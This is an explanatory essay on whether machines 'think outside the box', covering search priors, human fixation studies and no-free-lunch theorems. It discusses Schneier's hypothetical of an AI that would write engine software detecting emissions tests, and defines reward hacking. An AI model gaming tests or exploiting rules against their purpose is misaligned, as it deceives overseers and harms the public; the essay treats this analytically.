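# Do human intuition and common sense limit how machines solve problems? What "thinking outside the box" means for AI

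## What is "the box", and why would a machine be outside it?

To "think outside the box" is to solve a problem in a way that habit or convention would not suggest. The phrase usually describes people, but since at least 2021 some have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). People look for answers using intuition and common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, people and unwritten rules that nobody has to explain to them. Intuition and common sense save a great deal of effort but also hide some answers, and the idea is that a machine with neither might find what people miss. People disagree about whether machines are in that position, partly because "the box" can mean several things.

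The origin of the idiom is unclear, but its early history involves a puzzle with nine dots in three rows of three. The solver has to join them all with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. The puzzle-maker Sam Loyd published a version in 1907, with eggs for dots. People tend to keep the pen inside the square that the dots form, where four lines are never enough, although the instructions don't require this. Psychologists have run experiments to find out exactly what makes the puzzle hard. In the solution, the first line starts at the bottom left dot and runs up the left-hand column to one space past the top dot. The second runs diagonally down through the middle dot of the top row and the middle dot of the right-hand column, to a point one space to the right of the bottom row. The third goes back along the bottom row to the starting dot, and the fourth runs diagonally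 through the centre to the top right dot. In 1954 a Dallas newspaper column used the puzzle to advise readers to go outside the dots, and by 1971 "think outside the box" had appeared in print next to the same puzzle.

### The terms of a search

Suppose someone has lost her keys somewhere in the house and has ten minutes to find them. The places they could be make up the search space, which is the set of all candidate solutions that the problem's representation allows. The representation is the way the solver has set the problem up, here as a question of where in the house the keys are. Her prior is what she expects before she looks, in this case that the keys are more likely to be in the coat pocket than in the bathroom cabinet.

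Her prior comes partly from past losses, but these can support more than one generalisation. If she found the keys in her raincoat on three wet days, that fits "they are in whatever I wore last" and "they are in the raincoat" equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Learning algorithms need one as much as people do, because data alone do not determine what to predict about a new case.

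A solver's proposal distribution is the probability that the solver comes up with each candidate. It usually follows the prior, but not exactly. The person looking for her keys may think the desk is more likely and still try the coat first because it hangs by the door. Now suppose the keys are in the fridge, where they ended up with the shopping. The fridge is in the search space but has a tiny share of her proposal distribution, so the ten minutes will probably run out before she tries it. Her box is the set of places she is likely to try in those ten minutes.

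Researchers use "proposal distribution" in much this sense for language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a study of how to use extra computation to answer a question, distinguishes the distribution a model draws its answers from and the verifier that picks the best one. Researchers can work on either independently, by changing what the model proposes or by drawing more answers from the same distribution and choosing better among them.

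### Schneier's argument

Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, predicted in April 2021 that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems at a speed and scale that no human hacker could match. His essay, *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021), also posted on his own site as *When AIs Start Hacking*, condenses a longer report for Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He uses "hack" to mean something that a system's rules allow but that defeats their purpose, and that the system's designers neither intended nor foresaw.

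He gives two reasons why machines should be good at this. The first is that AIs consider more possible solutions than people do and, more importantly in his view, more types of solution, including paths too complex for anyone to hold in mind. He cites the old estimate that people can keep track of about seven items at once, and says an AI has no comparable limit. The second is that AIs do not think in terms of the context, norms and values that people share. Human instructions always leave things out, and common sense fills the gaps. A person fetching coffee for a colleague pours a cup from the nearest pot or walks to the corner shop, and does not need to be told not to buy a plantation in Costa Rica or tear a cup from a bystander's hands. A machine that works only from the stated goal has no grounds for ruling those options out.

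Schneier's main example is engine software. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and switched on the emissions controls only during them. Outside the tests, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cheating was discovered only because scientists at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. No AI was involved, but Schneier imagines asking one to design engine software that maximizes performance and still passes the test. Unless the programmers also specify that the software must behave the same way in and out of tests, the AI might arrive at Volkswagen's solution without understanding that it harms others or breaks the law. It would think "out of the box" because "it won't have a conception of the box". In the longer report, he adds that it would have no conception of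 the limits of existing human solutions either.

The Volkswagen example shows how a solver without norms could treat a forbidden candidate as an ordinary one. It does not show that a machine will come up with candidates that would never occur to a person, because people did think of the Volkswagen solution. If other engineers left it alone, it was likely because they knew it was cheating, not because they lacked imagination. Lacking norms and searching widely are separate traits. A machine might know every human norm and still search more widely than people do, or know none and search only a narrow range of candidates.

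Schneier also concedes that before an AI can optimise anything, someone has to put the rules of the environment into a form a computer can use, set a goal, and supply feedback on how well the machine is doing. Chess already has all of this, but most human activities don't, and he expected their ambiguity to protect them for a while. Hockey players, for example, once discovered that a curved stick blade made shots faster and more accurate, and the rules didn't cover curved blades because nobody had thought of them. To find that hack, an AI would need to understand the players' bodies and the aerodynamics of stick and puck as well as the rulebook, and in 2021 he called this science fiction. He expected the first machine-made hacks in finance, whose rules are already close to algorithms.

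This concession matters more than he suggests, because whoever formalises the problem defines the search space, so a machine of the kind he describes searches freely only within limits that people have set. He thought machines could also get context by learning it from the whole of human writing, but he expected that to be many years away. He repeated the argument at a security conference in 2022, where, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*, he named teaching AI context as one remedy. Language models have since made learning from human writing the usual way to build an AI system, so his argument now has to be applied to machines rather different from the ones he had in mind.

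### Two rival views

Some researchers think such models pick up the human box along with the language. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), who specialize in reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded actions more likely), warn that an agent that learns to imitate human thought may inherit "fallacious methods of thought". An agent that learned from people 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits; 1,000 years ago, God; 300 years ago, Newtonian mechanics; and 50 years ago, quantum mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and an agent that cannot do this becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". An agent rewarded according to people's opinions of its proposals also cannot discover a strategy that those people underrate. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss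 and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint that language models asked for novel research ideas tend to recombine what is already fashionable in the literature. Silver and Sutton expect agents that learn from their own experience to move beyond inherited human thinking. This fits an older claim of Sutton's, recounted in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that researchers keep forcing their own intuitions into algorithms, but methods with little built-in knowledge and a lot of computing power win in the end.

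The other school says that every solver has a box. Any solver with a limited number of attempts, including a machine, has to try some candidates before others. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives reasons to expect the machine's box to have a different shape from ours. The hardware and learning algorithms differ, but he puts most weight on the pressures that formed the two kinds of mind. Evolution shaped animals to survive, while commerce shapes language models to solve the user's problem and get the upvote. A model does not die if it fails at some odd task, so it can have gaps where a person has none. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry". Schneier's report also says that the limitations of AIs are "different than ours", which fits this view better than his remark about having no conception of the box. If this view is right, machines will find some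 things that people miss, but will also miss things that people find easily.

### Outside whose box?

All three positions require a way to tell an answer outside the box from one that is merely odd. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and its risks, defines a creative surprise as an idea that "ranks high in your preference ordering but low in your search ordering". The preference ordering ranks candidates by how good they would be, and the search ordering by how soon the solver would consider them. He points out that rarity is not enough. A million-to-one accident in a physics experiment takes about 20 bits to report (the base-2 logarithm of a million), which makes it very surprising in the sense of information theory, but nobody would call it inventive.

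Yudkowsky uses the car as an example. An engineer in the age of horses would have been almost certain that a good vehicle should not be on fire, so would have considered a design that burns fuel on board very late in the search. The design is creative because the carriage moves. If someone poured petrol into a buggy, lit it and the buggy exploded, more experienced engineers would consider it a failure. Some standard of success has to stay in place for anything to count as a solution, and Yudkowsky calls this standard the one box that nobody can step outside.

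His two orderings translate directly into search terms. A solution's value replaces its rank in the preference ordering, and the probability that a given solver proposes it replaces its rank in the search ordering. A solution is then outside a solver's box when its value is high but the solver is unlikely to propose it within its budget of attempts.

The budget makes a real difference. If a solver has probability *q* of proposing some solution on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that the solution turns up at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at one in a thousand, ten attempts give a chance of about 1%, and three thousand give about 95%. A machine could therefore have exactly the proposal distribution of a human expert and still have a far larger box, simply because it can afford more attempts. That corresponds to Schneier's claim that AIs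 consider more solutions. His claim that they consider more *types* of solution is the stronger one, because it requires *q* itself to differ. (In either case somebody, or some verifier, still has to recognise the good answer among the thousands of poor ones.)

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has a formula that comes close to the same idea. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, scores the creativity of an idea as

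*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

where *p* is the initial probability that the person produces the idea, *u* is how useful it finally proves, and *v* is how far the person knew of that usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. Because the terms multiply, a perpetual motion machine scores zero however ingenious it looks. The first two factors match the definition above, and the third has no counterpart in it. Simonton includes it partly to exclude what he calls irrational suppression, where a person knows that an idea would work and fails to produce it all the same. With machines in the picture, that case is worth keeping. An honest engineer may know perfectly well that software which detects the test would pass the test, and never propose it, for reasons that few people would call irrational. It lies outside her box,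 and it lay inside Volkswagen's.

So nothing is outside the box as such, only outside somebody's. Artiles and colleagues build this into a measurement. They took 16,068 papers on language models and reduced them to 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a way of running an evaluation. One model learned which ideas plausibly belong together in a paper, a property they call coherence. Another learned from the past work of 39,791 authors how near any group of them stands to a given combination of ideas, which they call its availability. They then scored all 3,353,896 possible combinations of three ideas by

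*F* = (1 − *β*) × *z*<sub>C</sub> + *β* × *z*<sub>U</sub>

where *z*<sub>C</sub> is the standardised score for coherence, *z*<sub>U</sub> the one for unavailability, and *β* (0.7 in their main runs) sets how far to move away from what the community would think of anyway.

To test this, they built everything from papers published before 2025 and looked for combinations that first appeared in 2025. Selecting less than 1% of the candidates found these combinations at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, with extra weight on unavailability, the rate was 3.24 times chance, so the ideas furthest from anyone's box were much harder to predict, but still somewhat predictable. Coherence is a rough measure of value because it rewards combinations that resemble existing papers, so an excellent idea whose parts had never been combined before could score badly.

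When people say that an AI thinks outside the box, they could mean that it has a fair chance of proposing a good solution that people in the field would almost never propose. That solution is still inside the machine's own box, since the machine keeps finding it.

### Three things the phrase can mean

The nine dots puzzle has more answers than the famous one, and between them they illustrate three different senses of the idiom.

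The four-line drawing is an *unlikely candidate*. The instructions allow any four straight lines on the sheet, so the drawing was in the search space from the start, but people give it a low probability. A solver can find this kind of answer with enough varied attempts and a reliable way to check them.

Other answers need a *changed representation*. People usually take the dots to be points without size. If the dots are small discs instead, three slightly slanted lines can join all nine. If the paper is rolled into a cylinder, a single line can wind round it and pass through every dot. Neither answer can be found by searching only among solutions on flat paper with sizeless dots. The solver must first set the problem up differently, which, in Schneier's 2021 account, people did for the machine.

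Another solver covers all nine dots in one stroke, using a brush as wide as the whole square. The written instructions permit this, but most people who set the puzzle would object. This is a *broken unwritten rule*, and it is what Schneier means by a hack. When a learning system scores well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. The categories can overlap, since some people would object to the cylinder as well. Answers that break an unwritten rule need not be hard to think of, and the Volkswagen software wasn't. Schneier's explanation was that a machine would produce such software because it didn't know the rule, but a system that knew the rule and gave it no weight would write the same software.

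## Do intuition and common sense help or hinder people?

Intuition and common sense help people most of the time, and one way to measure how much is to take them away. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) did this with a simple platform game in which the player moves along ledges and up ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink blob, and takes a key to a door. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. Players hardly needed more instruction because they already knew what keys, doors and spikes are for. On average, they finished in 1.8 minutes and died 3.3 times.

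The researchers then made new versions of the game, each of which made one kind of everyday knowledge useless. The shortest route to the door stayed the same, and 120 new players tried each version.

| Change to the game | Knowledge that no longer helps | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.8 |
| Reversed arrow keys | What the controls do | about 3 |
| Gravity pulling sideways | Things fall down | about 3 |
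| Ladders that need an odd sequence of key presses | How to use a familiar object | 3.6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | What each object means | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like ledges and ladders | What a figure can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| Coins and ice cream in place of enemies and spikes, fire in place of ladders | Meanings, which now mislead | 6.1 |
| A different look for every ledge and ladder | Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 |
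| Dummy blocks all along the ledges | Things that stand out are worth a visit | 7.7 |
| All visual knowledge about objects masked at once | All four kinds: meaning, use, likeness and standing out | 20 |

The specific facts most people would mention first, such as that keys open doors, mattered less than two very general assumptions: that a distinct object is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire such knowledge in roughly the order of its importance to the players, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. Players took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, which gave them no information.

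The 20-minute average came from combining all of the masks, and no single change came close to it. Players of that version died about 40 times and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average probably understates the difficulty because it leaves out people who never finished.

Meaningless graphics slowed people down but not a learning algorithm. The full game was too large for the algorithms of 2018, so the researchers used a smaller one to test a reinforcement learning program with "curiosity", meaning that it earned extra reward for finding unfamiliar situations. In a first comparison on a small game, forty people needed about 3,000 key presses with the ordinary graphics, and another forty needed 6,500 with meaningless ones. The program needed about 4 million either way. It also did no worse when the researchers hid what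 objects meant, which things were objects, or what the figure could climb.

But when things that looked alike no longer behaved alike, the program took nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues blame its convolutional network, a design that applies the same pattern detectors to every part of an image and so builds in an expectation that similar-looking things are similar. The program had no common sense, but it did have an inductive bias, and it suffered when the bias stopped fitting the game. (These figures average only five successful runs per version, so they are rough.)

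### The first idea that works

The knowledge that helps people find an answer quickly can also stop them from looking for a better one. In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure amounts of water using three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3).

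Luchins gave his volunteers five problems in a row that this recipe could solve. He followed them with problems such as jars of 15, 39 and 3 and a target of 18. The recipe still works, since 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18, but adding 15 and 3 is much easier. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, report that over 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method. Luchins then gave them a problem that the recipe could not solve, such as jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Of those who had practised the recipe, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group who had skipped the practice problems.

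Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. It is a form of fixation, in which people fail to find a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first. Sticking to the recipe while it worked was reasonable, since it had worked five times and looking for a shortcut takes effort. On the last problem, the recipe plainly failed and many volunteers decided that the problem had no solution, which is harder to excuse.

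Warnings helped somewhat. When Luchins had people write "Don't be blind" on their papers, over half used the simple method from then on. But people did worse under pressure. When he told one group of schoolchildren that the test was timed and would affect their grades, only three of the 98 (3%) solved the problem that the recipe didn't work on, compared with 42% without the pressure.

People can fixate on objects as well as methods. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall so that it would not drip on the table. Most tried to tack the candle to the wall or stick it there with melted wax. Very few thought of emptying the box, tacking it to the wall and standing the candle in it. Duncker called this functional fixedness, a mental block against using an object for anything but its usual purpose.

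Small changes in how the problem is presented make a large difference. When R. E. Adamson repeated the experiment in 1952, people who received the box empty were about twice as likely to solve the problem. In a written version that Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave to Stanford students in 2003, 23% solved it from the original wording, and about half did when the materials were underlined. The people who failed knew that a box can hold things up, but they hadn't thought of this box as a separate item they were free to use.

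Trying harder doesn't seem to help. In 1962 Sam Glucksberg offered some people up to $20 for solving the candle problem quickly. When the tacks were presented in the box, these people did worse than those offered no prize.

People may also fail to notice that their experience has influenced them. In an experiment by Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz (1951), people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging, and the only heavy objects available were an electrical switch and a relay. Those who had just wired a relay into a circuit all used the switch as the weight, and most of those who had wired a switch used the relay. When asked why, they said the object they had picked was obviously better.

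### Chess players who miss a shorter mate

The volunteers in these experiments had practised on only five jar problems, so the results don't show whether real expertise causes fixation or protects against it. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this by giving strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen to make a black piece block its own king's escape. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud as they worked.

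Everyone saw the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, as did three of the six international masters and two of the eleven masters. None of the eleven candidate masters found it. The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and every player who had missed the shorter mate now found it.

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues showed the altered position to weaker players who had never seen the first one. Among club players two standard deviations above the average rating, 63% found the three-move mate, compared with 13% at one standard deviation above average and none at the average. International masters, masters and candidate masters, respectively, had found it at similar rates in the original position. The familiar solution had therefore lowered strong players' performance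 by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. The groups were small, but they found similar differences with other positions.

The researchers showed both solutions to twelve other strong players, who guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. Only 18% of masters and no candidate masters did.

The players who missed the shorter mate probably did so because their attention kept returning to the mate they had already seen, not because they stopped looking too soon. They spent only eight or nine seconds on the search, but those who succeeded needed no longer. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment that tracked players' eyes. The candidate masters who could see a smothered mate said they were looking for alternatives, but their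 eyes kept going back to the squares that mattered only for that mate. None of them found the three-move mate, while everyone in a matching group whose board had no smothered mate found it. The first group believed they had widened their search when they were mostly still considering the same narrow range of moves.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices and found much the same. When the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it and kept looking at that part of the board throughout. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. So fixation was strongest when the familiar move was good enough to have no obvious flaw.

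The grandmasters' success is evidence against the popular idea that too much knowledge closes the mind. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, wrote that the people who make fundamental inventions are almost always very young or new to their field. In this experiment, the players who knew the most were the least hindered by their knowledge. Like everyone else, they noticed the smothered mate first, but Bilalić and colleagues suggest that they also knew the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind within seconds.

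### Drawing outside the dots

In the chess experiment, every expert found the other solution once the familiar one was removed. The nine dots puzzle is harder. *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022) reports a usual success rate of under 5% after ten minutes. If people failed only because they keep the pen inside the square, telling them they can leave it should make the puzzle easy.

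In *The nine-dot problem*, Burnham and Davis (1969) gave people a dozen versions of the puzzle. Telling people they could leave the square helped only slightly, and adding two dots outside it helped much more. In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba also told people to draw outside the dots. Ormerod and colleagues note that these people did so but often still failed.

Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich give a reason in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*. A person who stays inside the square has relatively few lines to try, none of which lead to a solution. Once lines can start, turn and end anywhere on the paper, there are unlimited possible drawings, and knowing that it is allowed to leave the square doesn't help the person choose which to try first.

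To find out how much more help people need, researchers divided 136 people into four equal groups. One group had the ordinary puzzle. A second had arrows inside the dots showing the direction of the lines in a solution, which made no significant difference. For the third group, the arrows also marked the dot where three of the lines meet, and the odds of solving the puzzle were about six times those with the ordinary version. The last group also had two faint extra dots at the turning points outside the square. Together these hints gave away most of the answer, and the odds were about 34 times those with the ordinary version.

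Even people who have had the insight can fail to use it. In an earlier study, Ormerod and colleagues asked 40 people who said they had solved the puzzle before to solve it again. Sixteen failed in two attempts of 30 seconds each, although 13 of them remembered the puzzle's famous lesson and drew outside the dots.

Removing a constraint adds candidates to the search without identifying a solution, so a solver with the same number of attempts can try only a smaller share of them. This is a problem for the claim that machines will find what people miss because machines lack people's assumptions. A machine that had never thought of the nine dots as a square would be in the same position as Weisberg and Alba's volunteers after the hint, with a great many lines to choose from. It would still need a way to identify the promising ones, or a very large number of attempts.

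### Insight as a change of representation

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson explained insight as a change in how a solver represents the problem. People form their first representation from what they perceive and already know, and they search within it until they get stuck. They can then get unstuck in three ways. In *elaboration*, they add something they had overlooked. In *re-encoding*, they describe part of the problem differently, for example by treating the tack box as a shelf. In *constraint relaxation*, they drop a requirement they had imposed on themselves, such as staying inside the square. They then search again, and the nine dots puzzle shows that this search can be harder than the first.

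A puzzle that Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied in 1990 shows how much a change of representation can achieve. Cutting two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them exactly, if each covers two neighbouring squares? Someone who starts laying dominoes can try arrangements for hours, but thinking about colours gives the answer. Every domino covers one black square and one white, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work.

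Kaplan and Simon did not regard insight as a special kind of thinking. They argued that a problem like this is hard because the space of possible moves is too large to search, and that people do better when the important feature is easier to see. Öllinger and colleagues accept that making the feature easier to see helps, but object that search alone does not explain how a solver moves from one space of possible moves to another.

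Ormerod and colleagues also criticize Ohlsson's theory that failure leads people to relax their constraints, because it doesn't specify where people should look next, and the possible places are endless. They build on an older theory that people choose lines that seem to make enough progress. A solver divides the number of dots left by the number of lines left and accepts any line that covers at least that many dots.

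This explains why people keep trying to draw around the square. With nine dots and four lines, each line has to cover 2.25 dots on average. Drawing down the left side covers three, which leaves six dots for three lines. The bottom and right sides then cover two new dots each, exactly the required rate. The solver gets into trouble only at the last line, which can't cover both of the remaining dots. If the puzzle allows only three lines, each must cover three new dots, and drawing around the square falls short on the second line.

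Ormerod and colleagues therefore predicted that the three-line puzzle, with its slightly slanted lines, would be easier. They tested 136 adults, and 35% solved it, compared with 12% for the four-line version. After working on the three-line puzzle and seeing its answer, 42% then solved the four-line one. Starting with four lines gave no such advantage on the three-line version. The researchers conclude that people get new ideas by comparing their failed attempts, noticing for instance that lines can differ in length and angle, so it helps to fail early. They acknowledge that being allowed three lines may instead make people see three rows of dots rather than a square.

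### Do children have fewer fixed ideas?

If experience causes fixation, young children should show less of it, and in some experiments they do. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter (2000) found no sign of functional fixedness in five-year-olds. By age seven, children treat an object's intended purpose as special. One explanation is that five-year-olds see any use of an object as being as good as any other.

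Growing up among specialised gadgets does not seem to be what makes people fixate on an object's usual function. German and Clark Barrett (2005) tested the Shuar, who live in the Ecuadorian Amazon and at the time used few manufactured objects. Shuar participants were also slower to pick an object for an unusual use when they had just seen what it was designed for, although in one of the two tasks they solved the problem as quickly as participants who had not.

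Christopher Lucas and colleagues (2014) compared how well children and adults learn the form of a causal relationship, such as whether one cause is enough or two have to act together. They described the children as better learners than the adults, "or at least more open-minded". An adult who has mostly seen causes that work alone strongly expects that kind of rule, and so needs more evidence to consider another.

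Results from the water-jar problems are less favourable to children. Among Luchins's pupils, aged nine to twelve, the older ones were generally more fixated than the younger, but he did not control for schooling or intelligence. He later compared 140 ten-year-olds with 79 college students and 21 older adults. Fixation on the practised recipe increased with age as long as the recipe worked, but the students were better at giving it up when it failed. On the problem it could not solve, 56% of the students showed the effect, compared with 68% of the children and 69% of the older adults.

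### When a prior pays and when it costs

The knowledge that guides a search can also narrow it. *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which strong chess players looked more than intermediate players did at the pieces that mattered for the best move. This difference appeared within their first five glances. Bilalić and colleagues regard fixation on one solution as the downside of an efficient mechanism, because someone with an adequate solution usually has little to gain by looking for another. In their own experiment, for example, missing the three-move mate would not have mattered in a real game, because the smothered mate also wins by force.

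Prior knowledge hinders people more when a better answer lies somewhere they wouldn't expect and nothing prompts them to look there. Dubey and colleagues built a small game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. However, the researchers designed the game so that this assumption would lead people to miss rewards, and a random player would make almost no progress in most platform games.

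How often an intuition has to be right to be useful depends on how many attempts the solver gets. Suppose a problem has 1,000 candidates, one of them correct. A solver that picks at random, with repeats allowed, needs 1,000 attempts on average. If it instead spends half its attempts on ten favourites and half on the other 990, it needs an average of 20 attempts when the answer is among the favourites and 1,980 when it isn't. A solver that can keep going until it succeeds therefore saves time on average only if its favourites include the answer more than half the time.

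With only ten attempts, favourites can be much less reliable and still help. Random choice succeeds about 1% of the time. The solver with favourites succeeds 40% of the time when they include the answer and 0.5% when they don't, so it does better than random choice even if they include the answer in only one or two problems out of a hundred. People usually have time for just a few attempts, so even rough intuitions are useful to them. A machine that can make millions of attempts needs intuitions less and can lose more by following a bad one.

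This calculation assumes that the solver has some chance of trying each candidate. A solver who only lays dominoes on the cut chessboard will never try counting colours, however many attempts they make.

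## Can any machine search without priors?

A machine needs no prior if it can try every candidate. Noughts and crosses has only 765 essentially different board positions, so a computer can check them all. In most problems, though, a solver can try only a small fraction of the candidates, so its chance of success depends on how much probability its proposal distribution places on the right answer.

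The earlier formula for finding an answer within *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*, shows how much this matters. Suppose a problem has a trillion (10^12) candidates, one of them correct. An expert who thinks the answer unlikely proposes it one time in a million and has time for 1,000 attempts. A blind search gives every candidate the same chance and makes 10,000 attempts. A machine with its own prior also makes 10,000 attempts, but proposes the answer one time in a thousand.

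| Solver (invented figures) | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| Blind search | 1 in a trillion | 10,000 | about 1 in 100 million |
| Expert's prior with the machine's attempts | 1 in a million | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Machine's prior with the expert's attempts | 1 in a thousand | 1,000 | about 63% |
| Machine | 1 in a thousand | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

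Although the expert has poor intuitions about this problem, she is about 100,000 times as likely to succeed as the blind search. The machine outperforms her because it has a different prior and makes more attempts. If it had no prior, it would be the blind search. On another problem, the same machine might almost never propose the answer that the expert thinks of first.

Ventura and Brown show in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* how quickly blind search becomes hopeless as the search space grows. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 1,340 are words in the Scrabble dictionary, so typing three random letters produces a word 7.6% of the time, and ten tries give better than even odds of finding at least one. They then consider the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible 410-page book. By their rough estimate, only one book in 10^655,980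 consists entirely of English words, and most of those would still make no sense.

Composing the books from whole words instead of letters would remove most of the nonsense, but only because someone had put knowledge of English into the representation. There would still be far too many books to search.

### The no free lunch theorem

Failed attempts can also guide a search. Suppose a lock has twelve dials with ten digits each, which makes a trillion codes. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and needs at most 120 tries. But he is assuming that a click means the digit is right. If the lock clicked at random, the clicks wouldn't help him find the code.

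Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no strategy uses feedback well on every possible problem. In their framework, a problem *f* is any assignment of scores to candidates. A search algorithm looks at the candidates it has tried and their scores, then picks a new one. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a version of the result that holds for any two algorithms *A* and *B*:

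Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*)

Here Φ is any measure of performance based on the scores found, such as the best score so far, and E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) is the expected performance of algorithm *A* on problem *f* after it has tried *m* different candidates. The sum covers every possible problem and gives each the same weight. An algorithm that beats another on some problems must therefore lose to it by the same total amount on the rest, even if the other guesses at random.

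An invented example shows why. Each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, which gives eight possible arrangements, and a solver may open two drawers. One solver always opens the top drawer and then the middle one. Another opens the top drawer, then the middle one if the top held a coin and the bottom one if it didn't. Both find at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. If the only coin is in the middle drawer, only the first solver finds it, and if the only coin is in the bottom drawer, only the second does. The contents of the top drawer don't help in choosing the next one, because whatever it holds, the middle and bottom drawers each hold a coin in half of the remaining arrangements. The same is true across all possible problems, because every continuation is equally common whatever the results so far.

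The theorem has a counterpart for learning from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) states that, for any given level of error, every learning algorithm has that error in the same number of possible situations. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same favourite learning methods. The first tests the methods on data held back from training and uses whichever did best, which is standard practice. The second uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two scientists predict equally well. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct a world in which the second scientist wins, and hard to imagine anyone choosing that way. He concludes that scientists share a prior about what the world is like, although nobody has managed to write it down.

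### Real problems are not drawn at random

The standard objection is that nobody has to solve problems picked at random from all possible ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program that outputs a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. An average that weights all problems equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

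Real data contain patterns that make them easier to compress than random data. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights, to compress the labels in collections of images and tables. The compressed labels took up far less space than random labels would need. The researchers also rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and fed them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. One learner with a general preference for simple patterns can apparently do well in many unrelated fields.

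This shows that methods are not all equally good in practice, and Wolpert and Macready never claimed otherwise. They accept that real problems have structure, but reply that structure alone does not justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to fit the problem's actual structure. They support this with a further result, that all algorithms also perform equally when averaged over every possible distribution of problems instead of every problem.

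The part of their analysis that survives the objection is a formula for how well an algorithm does when some problems are more likely than others. In simplified notation, it is

P(*φ* | *A*) = Σ<sub>*f*</sub> P(*f*) × P(*φ* | *f*, *A*)

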